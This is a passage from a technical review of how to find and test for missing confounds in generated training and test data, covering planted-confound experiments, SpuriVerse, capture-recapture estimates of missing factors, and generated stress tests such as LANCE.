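### Starting from real data

Real examples can give a model information that neither it nor the designers had, such as the fact that half the fire hydrants in a dataset are in one car park.

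Drawing new examples for each prompt makes rare settings much more likely to be included. ALIA's single sample of 20 captions would usually miss a setting that appears in 1% of the images. With 50 prompts and a new random sample of 20 for each, the chance that the setting appears at least once is over 99.9%. The model still has to identify the setting, and more samples won't help if the captions don't mention it.

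The published results measure how real data affects accuracy or reward, not how many new factors it adds. ALIA's caption-based settings raised accuracy on Waterbirds, but they were all values of one factor that the designers had already chosen. DiCode's agent got more reward when the language model had an existing level and the agent's results to work from, but the model chose from a fixed list of game settings.

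RoboBuilder is a clearer case of new factors, because its coding agent added slipping gears and other missing effects to the simulator after it was given videos of real robots. Many engineers know that gears slip, and a language model could have included this if prompted, but the videos showed that slipping mattered for these particular robots.

Training data is a poor source for factors that never varied during collection. Repair logs, user complaints and near-miss reports may be better, because people write them when something has gone wrong. A warehouse's repair log, for example, might mention dust on a camera lens that was clean in every training image.

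## How can one test whether the list of factors is wide enough?

Researchers usually test a proposer by training a model on data that varies the factors it lists, then measuring the model's accuracy on a well-known benchmark such as Waterbirds. A good score shows that varying those factors helped on that benchmark, but it is weak evidence that the proposer would find a confound nobody has described yet.

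### Why familiar benchmarks say little

A recent language model may name the confound in Waterbirds only because its training data describes it. Method designers also know the confound in advance, so they can adjust their prompts and filters until the system finds it.

Ravuru and Srivastava report that their procedure "independently rediscovers" the word-overlap and negation shortcuts in MNLI. Researchers had described both by 2019, so the language model could have learned about them from those descriptions. The procedure also found that length and formatting affected the ratings in a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, but earlier papers had reported this too, so the same doubt applies.

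One quick check is to give the proposer only the dataset's name and ask for its confounds. If the proposer lists the right one without seeing any data, the benchmark can't distinguish discovery from memory. Failing to list it doesn't rule out memory, because the images might prompt recall that the name didn't.

### Planting an unfamiliar confound

Researchers can avoid the problem by creating a confound themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) to test tools that explain a classifier's decisions. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

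They then checked that the classifier had learned the planted signal. If c is the class that goes with the signal, they measured

score = P(answer is c with the signal | answer is not c without it).

A classifier counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85. The comparison classifiers scored below 0.1 for every signal.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, then used the tools to decide whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The team warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. None of the tools helped the unwarned group detect the problem, and only one helped the warned group, but only for visible signals. That tool measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user names, so the user first needs a proposer to suggest concepts.

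The same design would work for testing proposers:

1. One team chooses a set of confounds and plants each one in its own copy of a dataset. Some should be things a caption would mention, such as a red cup, and others things it would probably leave out, such as a slight tilt.
2. The team trains a classifier on each copy and checks that it relies on the planted confound.
3. Language models and people who know nothing about the plants receive the same material, and each may name the same number of factors.
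4. A judge who doesn't know who wrote each list counts how many lists name the confound.
5. The proposers also receive copies with nothing planted, which shows how often they would have named the factor anyway.

The second step matters because a model may not learn a weak correlation, and missing a confound that the model never learned should not count against a closed-loop proposer. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted cues in the prompts used to train language agents by reinforcement learning. When the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, the agents learned to run needless searches on maths problems that contained it. At 70% or below, this habit largely disappeared. The paper does not establish whether the threshold holds for other cues and larger training runs.

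Planting only one factor per dataset may also make the test too easy. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, which generates pictures of simple shapes and gives wrong training labels to chosen groups, such as all images with both a square and a circle, so the researchers know every blind spot they have created. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reports that, in experiments with SpotCheck, existing discovery methods struggled when a model had several blind spots.

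Planted confounds can't test a proposer that works from general knowledge alone. Nothing in a medical textbook would lead a language model to guess that researchers had put stripes on the X-rays. A fairer test for such a proposer uses real confounds that few people know about, such as the portable X-ray machine before it became widely known as a confound.

Either way, the test needs many confounds. If a model names 6 out of 10 and a person names 4, the difference could easily be luck. By a standard calculation, each proposer needs to be tested on about 100 confounds to reliably distinguish true rates of 60% and 40%.

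### Comparing lists on the same budget

Even if a proposer names the confound, its list may not be useful for training. Researchers can test this by training the same model once with each of four lists: one from the proposer, one from a person, one drawn at random, and one from somebody who knows the confound. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of generated images. With 1,000 images, a list of 5 factors allows 200 images per factor and a list of 50 allows only 20, so a proposer can't get the best result simply by naming everything.

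If A is worst-group accuracy, a useful measure is

share of the possible gain = (A_proposer − A_random) / (A_informed − A_random).

Suppose ordinary training reaches 60%, the random list 70%, the proposer's list 85% and the informed list 90%. The proposer's list achieves 75% of the possible gain over the random list (15 of 20 points). Without the random list, all 25 points above ordinary training would seem to come from the proposer's choice of factors, although randomly chosen factors provide 10 of them.

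Ravuru and Srivastava made part of this comparison on CivilComments, changing the list but not the training method. The untested list from a language model did about as well as a ranking of single words by their association with toxicity, which reached 64.80%. These results varied by about 4 and 7 points between runs, compared with 2 points for the fully tested list. They did not test a random list, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from balancing the data by any set of features. The figure for human labels came from an earlier study.

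### Leaving factors out of training

Another test simulates an incomplete list by leaving out one factor at a time. If a designer has listed background, lighting, season and camera distance, she can train a model on data that varies only the first three, then test it on changes in camera distance. She then repeats this with each of the other factors left out. If the model performs well on the missing factor each time, it may also perform well on factors she never thought of.

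A larger version of this test uses SpuriVerse, a collection of 124 confounds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected them from mistakes that a model had made on real images:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then examined its mistakes and attributed 1,717 of them to spurious correlations, naming the features that might have misled it. For example, an umbrella could suggest rain in a picture where the sun is shining.
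3. Two members of the team reviewed these cases, corrected the named features where necessary, and kept 194.
4. For each case, Stable Diffusion generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
5. The team kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the confounds, used another 10% to monitor training, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with five different splits. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Unseen" refers to the original images for the confounds left out of training, and "ordinary" to randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks.

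| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, unseen | Qwen2.5, unseen | Llama 3.2, ordinary | Qwen2.5, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images with confounds | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with confounds | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

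Guessing would get about 41% of the confound questions right. Training on generated images with confounds raised accuracy on unseen confounds by about 40 points. Training on the same number of ordinary questions raised it by 7 points for one model and slightly lowered it for the other, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. This is good evidence that training on a list of confounds can protect a model from some that aren't on it.

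The protection lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues think that the models normally rely on shortcuts to do well, and lose accuracy when training discourages this. But the models may also have learned a new shortcut. In the confound questions, the most obvious answer is usually wrong, so a model could do better simply by avoiding it. Questions where the obvious answer is right, such as ones where the umbrella does mean rain, would help to separate these explanations.

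The unseen confounds also resembled the ones in training. In 37% of SpuriVerse, the model is misled by the most eye-catching object, and in another 33% by an object that often accompanies the wrong answer. A model tested on umbrellas had probably trained on similar cases, such as ski poles that suggest skiing. A stricter test would leave a whole category of confounds out of training, which is closer to leaving a factor off the list.

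A general warning provided some protection without a list of factors. When GPT-4o was told that the image might contain spurious features and asked to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original SpuriVerse images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still hardly better than guessing. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about 2 points.

SpuriVerse could also be used to test proposers by checking whether they list the confounds it contains, but it is incomplete. GPT-4o rejected about 9,500 of its own mistakes before anyone on the team saw them, so any confound it failed to recognize was left out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model may have biased the selection.

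### Estimating how many factors are missing

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies it to two sources of death records. If the sources contain N_A and N_B cases, and N_AB cases appear in both, the estimated total is

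N = N_A × N_B / N_AB.

Suppose a person lists 20 factors, a language model lists 25, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have named 30. The model named 15 of the person's 20 factors, or three-quarters. If it also named three-quarters of all the factors that matter, its 25 must be three-quarters of the total:

N = 20 × 25 / 15 ≈ 33.

About three factors therefore seem to be missing.

The estimate assumes that the model is no more likely to name a factor the person named than one the person missed. In practice, the person and the model both tend to name the obvious factors, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. If the overlap is k times what chance would produce, the true total is k times the estimate. If k were 1.5, there would be 50 factors, and the lists would be missing 20 of them rather than 3. One cannot work out k from the two lists alone.

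Shared blind spots can make a list look almost complete when it isn't. In the earlier example, every proposer finds the same quarter of the factors hard and misses 20% overall. With 50 factors, the person and the model each name 40 on average, with about 35.4 in common, so together they name 44.6 different factors. The formula gives a total of 45.2, which suggests that less than one factor is missing, although more than five are.

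Factors that neither could name don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be 33 if 20 or 200 more of them existed.

A third list can help show whether the first two depend on each other. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, researchers always need at least one additional source to assess this. More lists also improve the estimate in software inspection, where several people look for defects in the same material. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. But if the extra lists come from language models that tend to miss the same factors, they may only make a low estimate look more certain.

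The estimate can also be far too high. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models as peer reviewers, describes a case where four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and a language model also found 14, with almost no overlap. If they had one flaw in common, the formula would give a total of 196, and if they had two, it would give 98. Half of the flaws the humans found concerned the experimental design, while five of those the model found concerned the work's applicability and limitations. When proposers concentrate on different areas like this, a small overlap doesn't mean the list is missing many items.

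The estimate also depends on how strictly the judge matches entries. In the example with 20 and 25 factors, a generous judge who finds 18 matches gets an estimate of 28, while a strict judge who finds 12 gets 42. Entries that don't matter also inflate the estimate, so it is better to include only factors that have passed some test on the data or the trained model. Even then, a high estimate is a reason to look for more factors, but a low one is less informative because both lists may have missed the same factors.

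### Generated stress tests

One can also use a wide list to test a finished model. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, had a language model rewrite one part of a photograph's caption, then had Stable Diffusion edit the photograph to match. Each edit changed the subject of the caption, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium, such as a sculpture in place of a photograph.

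ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 79.9% accurate on the original photographs and 74.0% accurate on the edited ones. Accuracy stayed at 79.9% when the generator reconstructed the photographs without editing them, so traces of generation alone did not cause the drop. But wrong labels might explain much of it. In a study, 15 people judged the original label still plausible for 95% of the edited images. If the classifier got the other 5% wrong, that would account for about 4 of the 6 percentage points lost.

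Changing the background had the largest effect, followed by changing the medium. The edits also exposed a less obvious weakness. The classifier stopped recognizing a dog sled when schnauzers replaced the huskies. But people chose the five kinds of edit and tested them on Hard ImageNet, a dataset whose strong cues were already known.

Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, use generated images to fill gaps in a test set. They wrote a list of eight factors, including day or night, clear or rainy weather, and sharp or blurry images. To find rare conditions, they use a model that matches images with text to label each test image for every factor. A program then checks whether images with a rare condition cluster together in a classifier's internal representation. If they do, the condition probably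 affects the classifier's answers.

The team tried this on wildlife photographs, 864 taken by day and 100 at night. The program correctly identified night as the most important gap, and an image generator turned the daytime photographs into night scenes. The table compares the F1 scores of two classifiers that decide whether a photograph contains an animal. An F1 score combines the rates of missed animals and false alarms, and the best score is 1.

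| Test set | Trained on day only | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with few night images | 0.705 | 0.694 |
| With generated night images | 0.591 | 0.642 |
| With more real night images | 0.603 | 0.645 |

The original test set gave the wrong classifier the better score, and the generated images corrected the ranking. They also corrected the ranking in a test of object detection on driving photographs.

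This shows that a test set can cover a listed condition better, but not that the list is complete. If the team had left night off the list, the program would not have checked for it. The generator also had to train on real night photographs from the same dataset, so night images were rare in the test set but available elsewhere. With a generator trained on the driving photographs instead, the two wildlife classifiers differed by only 0.06 on generated night images, compared with 0.37 on real ones.

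Rain and snow were harder. The labels were less accurate, and the generator often did little more than darken the sky and the scene, while real bad weather also brought wet roads, umbrellas and bare trees. A detector that fails on reflections from wet roads could therefore pass a generated rain test. Similarly, Prabhu and colleagues point out that their method may exclude changes that are hard to express in words. A longer list of prompts would not solve either problem if the generator can't produce the change. Testing the detector on wet roads would require real photographs of them.
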